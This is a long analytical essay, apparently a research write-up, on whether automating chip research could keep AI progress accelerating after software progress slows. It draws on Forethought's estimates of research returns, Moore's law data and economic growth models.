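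This view is compatible with expecting growth to accelerate. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu found it plausible that AI able to replace human labour broadly would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, though they thought high confidence unwarranted. Jones and Tonetti list that work among the papers that raise the possibility of explosive growth. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, as in the whole-economy view, research uses the same mix of goods and labour as everything else, so automating ordinary production also automates research.

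One reply is that an activity's size is a poor guide to its effect on growth. In the growth model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, automating a task in hardware research can raise growth far more than automating one in ordinary production. Chip research could therefore have a large effect on growth even if it employs few people.

The disagreement also narrows once robots build the chips, because Forethought's chip-production loop needs mines, factories and power stations, and expanding all of those means expanding much of the economy. The remaining dispute is whether the owners of AI would direct most of its labour towards chips or spread it widely. Chip output would grow much faster than GDP in the first case, while in the second, chips and the rest of the economy would speed up more or less together, and economic growth would rise noticeably before AI reached its most extreme abilities.

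### The facts in dispute

The dissenters and Forethought give different answers, or attach different weight, to these questions:

- Will software research slow because good ideas run out, or because researchers lack chips for their experiments? More chips cure only the shortage of chips.
- How much faster does chip technology improve when the number of researchers rises a thousandfold, and does the answer change when the researchers are copies of the same AI?
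- How far can plentiful design work make up for scarce physical testing, and for printing machines that only one company makes?
- How many months or years can AI take out of the manufacturing and construction cycles, and how good must the AI be first?
- Can machines do every task in mines, chip factories and power stations, or will people remain essential to a few of them?
- Would AI's owners earn more by putting it to work on chips than by using it elsewhere in the economy?
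- How many orders of magnitude can hardware add before it reaches physical limits, and how able will AI already be when hardware starts to add them?

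## Why software progress would slow, and what that leaves for hardware

How much new chips help stalled software research depends on why it stalled. More chips would restart progress if researchers have plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them on, but would only add computing power if the algorithms are already nearly as good as they can be. Software progress could also slow because ideas get harder to find, or because AI systems have to wait for data or for the next training run to finish.

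### Ideas get harder to find

Say software's r is 0.5, so that doubling software efficiency takes two doublings of cumulative research. A company has done a million researcher-years of work so far and now runs a million AI researchers. To double its software efficiency, it has to bring the total to four million, which takes three years. The better software lets the same chips run two million researchers, but the next doubling requires 12 million more researcher-years and takes six years. The one after that takes twelve. (For simplicity, the workforce grows only when a doubling is complete.)

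Suppose the company also doubles its chips each time software doubles. It has four million researchers after the first doubling, so the second takes three years again, and so does the third. If its chips quadruple each time, the second doubling takes a year and a half and the third takes nine months. The ideas are as hard to find as before, but the company has many more researchers looking for them.

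Software progress can also slow when good ideas remain but the AI can't find them. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found savings cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and its returns fell much more slowly. More copies of the same agents would have achieved little, so new chips would have helped mainly by allowing developers to train a better agent.

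### How strong the software loop is

Forethought estimates software's r at about 1.2 by adjusting one measurement. In Epoch AI's data on computer vision, efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. A more efficient method also lets a company train a more capable system. Forethought judges this to be worth twice as much as extra copies alone, which raises r to 2.8. Improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, raise it to about 4.

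Forethought then lowers r for three reasons. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers can't keep running more experiments, which lowers r to 3. They also miss out on the easy ideas that appear whenever more chips allow a larger scale, which lowers it to 1.7. Forethought subtracts another 0.5 because researchers will have used up more of the good ideas by 2030.

The upward adjustments nearly triple the original measurement and the downward ones more than cancel them, so the estimate of 1.2 depends more on judgement than on the computer-vision data. Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Two of the downward adjustments apply only because Forethought holds computing power constant. If chips kept improving, software's own r would be higher, even before counting any contribution from the hardware loops.

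The estimates of r that Chan and colleagues use, which range from 1.2 to 1.9, come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which compares progress in three fields of AI research with the number of people publishing in each. The central estimate is 1.89 for language models (90% interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). The third field's interval is 0.38 to 2.71, so only the language-model interval is entirely above 1. Computing power was growing fast in the years these data cover, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the apparent software gains may have depended on it. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, so the true r could be higher.

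Tadepalli gets a similar figure by dividing the growth rate of AI software efficiency by that of staff at the leading AI companies. He estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In his model, a software explosion requires a high enough r and AI taking over new research tasks fast enough. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, though he says this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency is the weaker condition in 80% of the simulations. More chips could make up for that weakness, because AI labour in his model is efficiency multiplied by the stock of chips, which he keeps fixed.

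Cunningham and colleagues instead calculate how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the research. They measure AI's abilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. One more point on the index takes roughly 15% more effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so a 15% gain in efficiency has taken about 15% more research effort. For AI progress to accelerate without more chips or staff, each additional point must make research at least 15% more productive.

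Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain since coding agents arrived in early 2025 has been about 9% a point. They inferred this from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that its Claude models made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points over the period, which works out at 9% a point if the benefit was close to zero at the start. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the gain per point has been rising, so an average over the whole period may understate the gain from the latest models.

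Taken at face value, the 9% figure means that the loop has nearly 60% of the strength it needs, a much smaller shortfall than Naam's factor of five to ten. But the figure is for a loop that still depends on people, so it is weak evidence of how far software would get once AI did all the research.

For that later stage, Forethought's simulation gives about a 40% chance that software alone would compress three years of AI progress into four months, and about a 20% chance that it would compress ten years into one. Forethought assumes that r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software efficiency and reaches zero at the ceiling. Starting from 1.2, r drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling and is still 0.6 at the halfway point. If the ceiling is 11 OOMs away, which is the middle of Forethought's range, r drops below 1 after slightly less than two OOMs.

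In this model, software progress slows down over far more of its total growth than it speeds up. For much of that growth, hardware feedback with an r well below 1 would be enough to keep overall progress accelerating. Forethought admits that r might fall faster or more slowly than it assumes. Erdil and Barnett are more pessimistic and doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude.

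### Experiments run short of chips

Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100 experiments a week, and five of those experiments lead to improvements. It then gets a hundred times as many AI researchers. They choose experiments better, so 20 of the 100 now succeed, but adding even more researchers would help little because every chip is in use. If the company doubles its chips, it can run 200 experiments and find 40 improvements a week. The new chips double effective compute directly and also double the pace of software progress.

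Whether AI research works this way depends on how well researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with 27 yearly records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 from how the companies changed their mix of staff and computing power as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. Any value above 1 means that extra researchers can make up for scarce chips, so a software explosion is at least possible.

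Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw computing power, assuming that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the company's biggest training run. The estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. In that case, they think it fairly implausible that software alone could produce an intelligence explosion.

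Both results come from the same spending records. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as buyers do when a cheaper input can replace a more expensive one. But the largest models grew so fast that a full-scale experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher, even though each unit of computing power cost less. If the price of computing is measured by the experiment, the companies spent a growing share of their money on it as its relative price rose, so researchers probably can't replace it.

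Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu's only data on research computing was a single report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year, which amounts to assuming that the number of full-scale experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that experiments took 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 and final training runs took 10%.

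If experiments have to be full-scale, new chips may not restart software progress as they do in the example above. A company that doubles both its chips and the size of its largest training run can run only as many full-scale experiments as before. To run more experiments, it has to grow its largest training run more slowly than its stock of chips. Better algorithms don't help either, because they increase the effective computing power for experiments and for the largest run in the same proportion.

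AI researchers might get around the shortage by predicting large-scale results from small tests, which Chan and colleagues note is already possible to some extent. They would have to keep getting better at this, though. A one-off improvement that shrank experiments to a thousandth of full size would let the company run a thousand times as many, but research would eventually hit the new limit.

### Algorithms near a ceiling

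Suppose software can improve only twofold before it reaches its limit. If chips become ten times as powerful, effective compute can rise at most twentyfold. Once software has reached the limit, another tenfold gain in chips raises effective compute only tenfold, and adding software researchers cannot raise it further.

Forethought estimates how far away that limit is by comparing AI training with human learning. A person's brain does the equivalent of about 10²⁴ calculations over a lifetime of learning. If the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10²⁸ calculations to train, it will be four orders of magnitude less efficient than a person. Both numbers are uncertain, so Forethought widens its estimate of the gap to a range of two to six. It then lists ways an ideal learner could do better than a person.

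| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Learning from much more data than fits into a lifetime | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only what is relevant | 3 to 10 times |
| Better material to learn from | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
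| Better communication between copies than language allows | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low figures gives about 4 OOMs, and multiplying the high ones gives about 14. Forethought reduces the 14 to 10 because it seems extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 OOMs between AI and people gives a total of 6 to 16.

Most of these figures are guesses. The largest gain comes from assuming that the brain follows a rule for training language models, though it has about 10¹⁴ connections and takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years. Forethought acknowledges that the brain might follow a completely different rule. Software has also never improved this much before. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the computing power needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which is less than three orders of magnitude.

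The comparison with people is open to dispute. If evolution did much of the brain's training, a lifetime of learning is only the last stage of a much longer process, and AI is not as far behind as it looks. *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, replies that the human genome is only about 3 gigabytes, while the largest AI models take up terabytes. Evolution may have found a good way to learn, but the genome is too small to store what such a model learns in training. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a LessWrong post, also thinks the brain learns from much less data than today's neural networks need, but agrees that the comparison is hard to make precise. Even if the brain needs less data, that doesn't show how much less computation it needs, and Forethought's estimate is about computation.

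In Forethought's bumpy scenario, software progress slows after about three orders of magnitude. If the ceiling is at least six orders of magnitude away, it is unlikely to cause that slowdown, and scarce ideas, chips or data would be more likely causes.

Software can also seem to reach a ceiling when only part of it has. Suppose a training run spends half its computing power on a step that AI can improve and half on a step that it can't. Even if AI reduces the computing power needed for the first step to zero, the run still needs half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". The spurt ends unless AI also learns to improve the second step, but better chips can speed up both.

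More chips might even raise the ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms for the main training run have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales and only 1.5-fold at small ones. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured gain may come from a handful of changes that work best at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with this equation:

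C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is the AI's capability, A is the quality of its algorithms and T is the computing power used to train it. With A at 1,000 and T at 100, C is 10,000, and better algorithms can't raise it. If T rises to 1,000, C rises to 1,000,000, so ten times as much computing power makes the AI a hundred times as capable. If capability worked this way, software progress could stall on today's chips, but better chips could still make the AI much more capable.

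However, growing computing power may have led researchers to algorithms that suit large training runs. If their stock of chips were fixed, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

### Data and training time run short

Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of AI progress. AI companies increasingly have their models attempt problems and learn from whether the attempts succeed. More chips help only if they can check the attempts. If a thousand chips can test a million computer programs a day, ten thousand can test ten million. But an AI that learns biology from a laboratory with room for 100 trials a week gets 100 results a week, however many chips it has.

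Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that a shortage of data would slow a software explosion without stopping it, because software progress consists of getting the same abilities from less data and computing power. The argument is weaker if most of that progress has come from better data, as Epoch AI suggests, because AI would then have to keep producing better data itself. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering the data for the main training run gives a one-time boost, but that AI could help design the practice problems models learn from later.

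Training time could also limit software progress. A training run can take three months or more, so a company that trains every new system from scratch gets at most about four generations a year. If its software becomes ten times as efficient, it can train a much more capable system in three months or an equally capable one in about nine days. Ten times as many chips would offer roughly the same choice if the company could spread the work across them. Forethought ran a version of its simulation in which faster training uses up some of the software gains, and its overall conclusions held. Companies can also improve an existing system without retraining it from scratch, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much improvement this allows.

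### The researchers left over

A company whose software research has slowed would still have an enormous automated workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a person's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error in either direction. The leading AI companies each employ thousands of people.

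This assumes that AI as good as the best researchers takes no more computing power to run than today's models. It also counts all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, including the part that serves its customers. On the other hand, any software gains before the slowdown would add to the workforce. Forethought cites a rough estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective compute might provide a thousand times as many copies, each four times as fast and significantly more capable.

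The cause of the slowdown affects how many of these AI researchers could move to chip research. If good ideas have become scarce or the algorithms are nearly as good as they can get, the company loses little by moving most of them. If there are too few chips for experiments, the company has a reason to shut down some of the AI researchers instead and use the chips they were running on for experiments.

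If a lack of data is what slows software progress, many AIs may have the wrong skills for hardware work. AI that learned mainly from problems with answers a computer can check might be very good at improving algorithms but mediocre at messier work. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress in the near term is more likely to accelerate narrowly, in this way, than broadly. Chipmakers would have limited use for AI that could optimise code but not work out why a manufacturing process had failed.

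Even if researchers had the right skills, progress would not speed up in proportion to their number. Forethought assumes that, with computing power fixed, doubling the number of researchers speeds up software progress by about 23%. If the same were true of chip research, a thousand times as many researchers would make it about eight times as fast. Forethought's range for this assumption would put the speedup between about three and about sixty times.

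## Whether chip research returns enough to speed itself up

Moving AI researchers from software to chips would speed up AI progress only if extra effort on chip research still produces better chips. The chip-technology loop can accelerate by itself if its r is above 1, meaning that chips become more than twice as good each time cumulative research on them doubles. The chip industry's record suggests an r of about 5. But that record ends in 2014, and AI might not get the same returns as the industry's engineers did.

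### Four decades of Moore's law

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats Moore's law as a doubling every two years in the number of transistors on a chip, the tiny switches that do its calculations. It estimates that keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

The 2017 working paper "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" adds up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, then divides it by the average income of American men with college degrees to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. That number grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 6.8% a year, while transistor counts grew by a steady 35% a year.

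An 18-fold increase in research is slightly more than four doublings. Transistor counts doubled between 21 and 22 times over the same 43 years, so each doubling of research brought about five doublings of transistors, which gives an r of 5, or a β of 0.2. (Yearly and cumulative research grow at about the same rate when growth is this steady.) If transistor counts had doubled only once a decade, r would have been 1.

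Few other fields come close. The table gives some of the values of β that Bloom and colleagues found, with r calculated as 1/β.

| Field | β | r |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 0.2 | 5 |
| Sales of listed American companies | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Productivity of the whole American economy | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Wheat yields | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Corn yields | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

For a given amount of progress, ideas got harder to find much more slowly in chips than in the economy as a whole. The productivity of chip research still fell faster each year, by about 7% compared with about 5% for research in general. Bloom and colleagues attribute this to how fast chip research grew. Computers are useful almost everywhere, so companies kept paying for more research and used up the easy ideas sooner.

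The result holds across different ways of counting researchers. When Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate how much of each company's research concerned semiconductors, they found only an eightfold increase in research, which gives an r of about 7. A broader count gives a 26-fold increase and an r of 4.6. Counting only Intel's research gives a 347-fold increase and an r of 2.6, but this mostly reflects the growth of one start-up, which accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

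Duplicated effort is a more serious problem. It doesn't affect the historical r, which compares total research, including duplicated work, with total progress. But Bloom and colleagues point out that duplication could be worse when research doubles within a year than when it grows gradually. Chip research took 43 years to grow 18-fold. Chan and colleagues write that an automated workforce could grow 100-fold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

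Suppose that λ, the parameter for duplicated effort, was 1 in the historical data, so that twice as many researchers made twice the progress. For software, Forethought assumes that doubling the researchers speeds up progress by about 23%, which corresponds to a λ of 0.3. If a sudden, large increase in AI researchers had the same effect on chips, r would drop from 5 to 1.5, and the loop would still accelerate, but only narrowly.

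### What the record leaves out

Recent arguments about how AI will affect chip progress still rely heavily on an estimate that predates the boom in AI chips. Davidson and colleagues used the 2020 paper for the hardware part of their 2026 growth model, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) repeats the 18-fold figure. *From AGI to ASI* also raises the possibility that automation will boost research far more than the growing scarcity of ideas slows it, but leaves open whether this will happen in AI research.

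Transistor counts are also an imperfect measure of computing power per dollar, which is what an AI company wants to increase. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip may not double its speed, and may change its price. Bloom and colleagues mention that chip designers had recently begun to put energy savings ahead of speed. If useful computing power per dollar had doubled every three years, the same growth in research would give an r of 3.4. If it had doubled every four years, r would be 2.6.

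The published paper includes a check of this kind, which Bui (2025) reproduces in slides also titled *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* The check replaces transistor counts with total factor productivity in chip-making, or how much the industry produces from all its inputs combined. Measured this way, research became 5 to 13 times less productive between 1975 and 2011, a fall of 3.2% to 6.1% a year. Calculating r also requires the growth rate of chip-making productivity. If it matched the 12.8% a year that Jones and Tonetti report for the computer industry, r would be between about 2 and 4. This estimate is rough because it combines data from two industries and two periods.

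Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds, the source of Forethought's starting figure, measured computing power per dollar and also got about 5. The choice of measure could plausibly halve r but is unlikely to bring it down to 1.

Some of the progress in chips may also come from other fields. A discovery in materials science can improve chips even though no chip company paid for it. Bloom and colleagues note that such help makes chip research look more productive than it is. If AI speeds up only the work that chip companies do, the return will be lower than it was historically, but if AI speeds up materials science as well, the return could be as high or higher.

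The estimate of 5 for r could also be too low. Companies may do some research mainly to protect their market position, and Bloom and colleagues suggest this as one reason research in general has become less productive. If a growing share of chip companies' research was of this kind, the research that improved chips grew less than 18-fold, and its r was above 5.

### Forethought's adjustments

Forethought starts with an r of 5 and adjusts it for what would happen if AI did the thinking in chip research.

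| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| None: all research inputs double | about 5 |
| Only thinking doubles, at 60% of the inputs | about 3 |
| Better chips also allow more capable AI | about 6 |
| r falls as researchers use up the easier ideas | about 4 |
| Current chip technology approaches its limits | "comfortably above 1" |

The upward adjustment for more capable AI has the largest effect. A company with better chips can run more AI researchers, and it can also train a better AI to do the research. This adjustment may well be too large, and Forethought makes the same one for software, so correcting it would lower both estimates. A more capable AI often needs more compute to run, which offsets part of the gain, and its extra ability might help much more with improving algorithms than with fixing a faulty manufacturing process. Without this adjustment, r would be about 2, assuming the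 next adjustment still reduces it by the same proportion.

A constant β already accounts for discoveries getting harder, since it makes each doubling of chip performance take more research than the last. In cutting r to 4, Forethought also assumes that β itself rises. If r for chips fell by an equal amount with each doubling, as r for software does in Forethought's simulation, it would stay above 1 for three-quarters of the way to the ceiling if it started at 4, and for half of the way if it started at 2, compared with a sixth for software.

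Forethought makes the last cut in deference to experts who think the current way of making chips is nearing fundamental limits, but doesn't quantify it. The limits would have to quadruple β to bring r down from 4 to 1. That could happen close to a physical barrier, where even an enormous research effort achieves almost nothing.

A new kind of chip could start the process again with easier gains. Bloom and colleagues found a similar pattern in cancer research, where productivity rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s and then fell. Engineers may also be able to arrange existing transistors better. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) uses the history of AI chips to argue that university researchers favour novel designs that rarely reach the market, while companies avoid risk and make small refinements. Larger changes in chip structure therefore go unexplored, and AI could search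 for them. Such design improvements would not make transistors smaller, though.

Forethought gives the chip-technology loop a 65% chance of accelerating progress by itself. That is rather low for a loop with a central estimate so far above 1, but the possible errors compound. If thinking is 60% of the inputs and λ falls to 0.3 when the AI researchers arrive, r is 0.9 before counting the effect of more capable AI. Including that effect raises r to about 1.8, and limits on chip technology could easily bring that down to 1.

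### Equipment that AI cannot replace

Chip companies spend their research budgets on equipment and materials as well as on salaries. Forethought assumes that thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to chip research. If AI doubles the amount of thinking and the other inputs stay fixed, total research input rises by 0.6 of a doubling, or about 52%. Doubling the thinking alone would then yield three doublings of chip performance, compared with five from doubling all the inputs.

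The exact percentage isn't critical, because with an r of 5 for all inputs, thinking would need to make up only 20% of them for r to reach 1. The bigger assumption is that thinking stays equally important however much of it there is. A laboratory with ten times as many ideas and the same number of test machines probably benefits less from the tenth batch of ideas than from the first.

The weak-links formula shows how much this could matter. Its elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra thinking makes up for a lack of equipment. The table starts from Forethought's 60%, holds equipment fixed and leaves out the later adjustments.

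| Thinking, compared with the start | r if σ is 1 | r if σ is 0.5 | r if σ is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Twice as much | 3 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Ten times as much | 3 | 0.7 | 0.03 |

Forethought's calculation matches the σ = 1 column. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the whole economy, and at that value the loop loses nearly all its strength by the time AI has increased the amount of thinking tenfold. So whether chip research can accelerate depends much more on σ than on the 60%.

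Holding equipment fixed is a harsh assumption. Chip companies could buy more of it, and AI could learn more from each test or replace some tests with simulations. Better chips run those simulations faster, so progress in chips also improves part of the equipment. But equipment would have to grow nearly as fast as the AI workforce to keep r at 3, and a workforce that grows a thousandfold within months would far outpace it.

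*Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* describes how the shortage might look in chip design. It proposes a system in which language models suggest designs, several levels of tests sort them, and the measurements inform the next round of ideas. The system is meant to assess thousands of designs a week. The paper predicts that once ideas are that plentiful, the capacity to evaluate them will become the main constraint. A company that tests designs in simulation can relieve much of that shortage by adding computing power. This is harder for a new manufacturing process, which eventually has to work on real silicon.

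### When software and chip research speed each other up

An r for chips alone leaves out how progress in chips and progress in software speed each other up. Forethought adds the two r values, based on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden. In 2026, Davidson and colleagues, including Halperin and Houlden, developed a fuller model, an "innovation network" in which research and automation in one sector raise research productivity in others. The model describes how the loops combine, but it isn't an independent check on Forethought's estimate for chips, because its hardware figure also comes from Bloom and colleagues.

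With two sectors, growth is explosive if

a × b > dS × dH

- a is the percentage by which chips that are 1% better speed up software research.
- b is the percentage by which software that is 1% better speeds up chip research.
- dS is the strength of diminishing returns in software research, after subtracting the help that better software gives to software research itself.
- dH is the same for chip research.

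Suppose a and b are both 0.6, and dS and dH are both 0.5. If chips improve by 1%, software research speeds up by 0.6%, which supports software that is 1.2% better. That speeds up chip research by 0.72%, which supports chips that are 1.44% better. This gain is larger than the original 1%, so growth accelerates, although it wouldn't in either sector alone. If a and b were 0.4, the original 1% would lead to a chip gain of only 0.64%, and the feedback would die away.

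Now suppose that AI does a share fS of the tasks in software research and a share fH of those in chip research. Better chips and better software both increase the amount of AI labour, so each speeds up both kinds of research. The condition then simplifies to

fS/βS + fH/βH > 1

When AI does all the research, both shares are 1. In the simplest case, each term then equals its sector's r, so Forethought can add the two r values.

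### The condition for the whole economy

The full model also includes ordinary production and research in the rest of the economy. Growth becomes explosive if

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1

- fY is the share of tasks that AI does in producing goods and services.
- fS, fH and fA are the shares that it does in software research, hardware research and research on all other technology.
- βS, βH and βA measure how sharply ideas get harder to find in those three kinds of research.
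- α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, such as machines and buildings, so 1 − α is the share that goes to labour.

Each term measures how much further AI labour grows after an initial 1% increase. If AI does a fifth of the tasks in hardware research, 1% more AI labour means 0.2% more hardware research. Dividing that 0.2% by a βH of 0.2 gives a 1% improvement in chips, which increases AI labour by another 1%. Hardware research alone then reaches the threshold.

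Production has no β because a company can buy a second machine without making a new discovery. Other research has the extra 1 − α because better technology raises output, and some of that output pays for more machines, which raise output again.

Davidson and colleagues' 13% threshold applies when AI automates every sector equally. The threshold rises to 17% if AI automates only software and hardware research, and to 20% if it automates only hardware research. The last two thresholds together imply a βS of about 1, so AI would have to do all the software research to reach the threshold through software alone.

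With a βA of 3.4 and an assumed labour share of 60%, the condition becomes roughly

fY + fS + 5fH + 0.5fA > 1

This shows why Davidson and colleagues single out hardware research. In their summary, its advantage over ordinary production is about ten to one, but in the condition itself, its advantage is five to one over ordinary production and ten to one over other research. Either way, an AI company that wanted explosive growth would get the most from automating chip research.

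The effect on growth rises steeply near the threshold. If AI does 8% of the tasks in every sector, the terms add up to about 0.6. An initial gain then leads to a second gain 60% as large as the first, a third 36% as large as the first, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the first gain. This roughly fits Davidson and colleagues' finding that 8% automation would double the economy's steady growth rate. At 12% automation, the total is about ten times the first gain.

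The condition also helps explain their simulation of a singularity within six years, the best-known example of explosive growth in this model. Fully automated software research contributes 1 to the sum and 5% automation elsewhere adds about 0.32, for a total of 1.32. Any labour share between 50% and 70% changes the total by less than 0.01. Software alone only just reaches the threshold, and the small amount of automated hardware research provides 0.25 of the 0.32 above it.

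### If software drops out

The same condition gives a rough answer when software has stopped improving. Suppose AI does all the software research, but the algorithms have reached their ceiling and the research yields nothing more. The software term falls from 1 to 0, and with 5% automation elsewhere, the sum is only 0.32. A 1% gain in AI labour from outside the loop would lead to further gains of less than half a percent in total. Feedback would add to the growth that investors pay for, but could not keep AI progress accelerating.

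AI would have to do about 18.5% of the tasks in hardware research to bring the sum back to 1. If software research still yields something, less automation is enough. The table shows the arithmetic, assuming AI does all the software research and 5% of the tasks in production and other research.

| Software's r | Share of hardware research that AI must do |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.5% |
| 0.25 | 13.5% |
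| 0 | 18.5% |

These shares look small for a company that has already automated all its software research. They also leave room for error in the historical estimate. With software at its ceiling, AI would have to do 31% of hardware research if r were 3 instead of 5, and 46% if r were 2.

The condition has no separate term for laboratory equipment. If equipment makes up 40% of the inputs to chip research and does not grow, AI can take over at most the other 60%, which is the thinking, and would have to do about 31% of that thinking to reach the 18.5% threshold. Even so, AI that did all the thinking could reach the threshold with an all-inputs r of about 1.5.

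Growth may still take decades to explode if the feedback is only just strong enough to reach the threshold. Without software's contribution, AI would have to do 25% of hardware research to match the simulation's total of 1.32. Even then, a singularity might not follow within six years, because new chips take longer to reach users than new software, and the condition leaves out such delays.

### How fast AI must take over new tasks

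All these thresholds depend on the assumption that tasks combine in the way economists call Cobb-Douglas, where σ is 1. Under this assumption, if AI does a fifth of the tasks in chip research, each doubling of AI labour raises research output by about 15%, however scarce human labour becomes in comparison. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do.

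When there are bottlenecks, the automated tasks matter less as AI labour becomes plentiful. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening". In their model, AI can offset it by taking over new tasks fast enough.

An example with Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3 shows how fast that might have to be. AI starts with 20% of the tasks in chip research, exactly enough for hardware research to reach the threshold by itself, and the number of human researchers stays constant. The middle column shows how much of AI's original weight in research remains if it takes over no more tasks. The last column shows how many tasks it must do to keep that weight, while people move to the remaining tasks.

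| AI labour, compared with the start | AI's weight if it still does 20% of tasks | Tasks AI must do to keep a weight of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 20% | 20% |
| 2 times | 5% | 29% |
| 10 times | 0.1% | 56% |
| 100 times | almost none | 86% |
| 1,000 times | almost none | 97% |

If AI stays at 20% of the tasks, doubling its labour just once takes chip research far below the threshold. If it keeps taking over tasks at the pace shown in the last column, the feedback stays as strong as it would be without bottlenecks. The required pace depends on σ. If σ were 0.5, AI would need to do 44% of the tasks after a tenfold increase in its labour and 89% after a thousandfold increase.

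So the low thresholds describe where explosive growth could begin, and AI would have to take over far more of the work to keep it going. The 2026 model does not establish how quickly that will happen. Davidson and colleagues say that whether growth explodes, and how fast, will depend partly on the pace of automation, tasks that resist automation, and physical limits on building computing power.

The requirement is hardest to meet in Forethought's bumpy scenario. If σ is 0.3 and the whole thousandfold gain from the software burst goes into AI labour, AI would have to be doing 97% of the tasks in chip research by the end of the burst. It would reach that share within months only if almost none of the remaining work required a person in a laboratory or a factory.

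## How fast the hardware loop can turn

Even if chip research is very productive, its results take a long time to reach AI. A better chip can help with the next design only after engineers have designed it, a factory has made it in quantity, and an AI company has installed the chips and trained a new system on them. This loop now takes roughly two to three years, and longer if the new chip needs new manufacturing machines.

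### Once around the loop

Bringing a leading-edge chip to market costs well over $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months, even with hundreds of engineers, according to *Design Conductor* (2026), a paper about an AI agent that designs processors. The table divides that time into steps and adds the training run that uses the new chips to produce better AI.

| Step | Time it takes now |
|---|---|
| Designing the chip and checking the design | about 1 to 2 years |
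| Making the first samples | 2 to 3 months, or 5 to 7 on a longer estimate |
| Testing the samples and correcting the design | months for each new version |
| Making the chips in volume | 3 to 4 months for the first batch |
| Training a new AI system | about 3 months |

The first row is roughly the 18 to 36 months minus the later steps. The factory times come from *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), which gives 8 to 12 weeks from a finished design to the first samples. That is hard to reconcile with *ZettaLith* (2025), a proposal for a new AI chip, which allows two to three months just to prepare the masks, the patterned plates used to print a circuit. Adding three to four months in the factory to the mask preparation gives the longer estimate. The table leaves out installation. *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019) reported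 that the whole process, from the start of design to chips running in a data centre, often took 18 to 24 months.

Checking a design can take up to 70% of the work, because a mistake that reaches the factory can require a new set of masks, which costs tens of millions of dollars. Wong and colleagues say the first version of a chip rarely goes into production. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14% of projects reported success with their first chips and 75% had fallen behind schedule.

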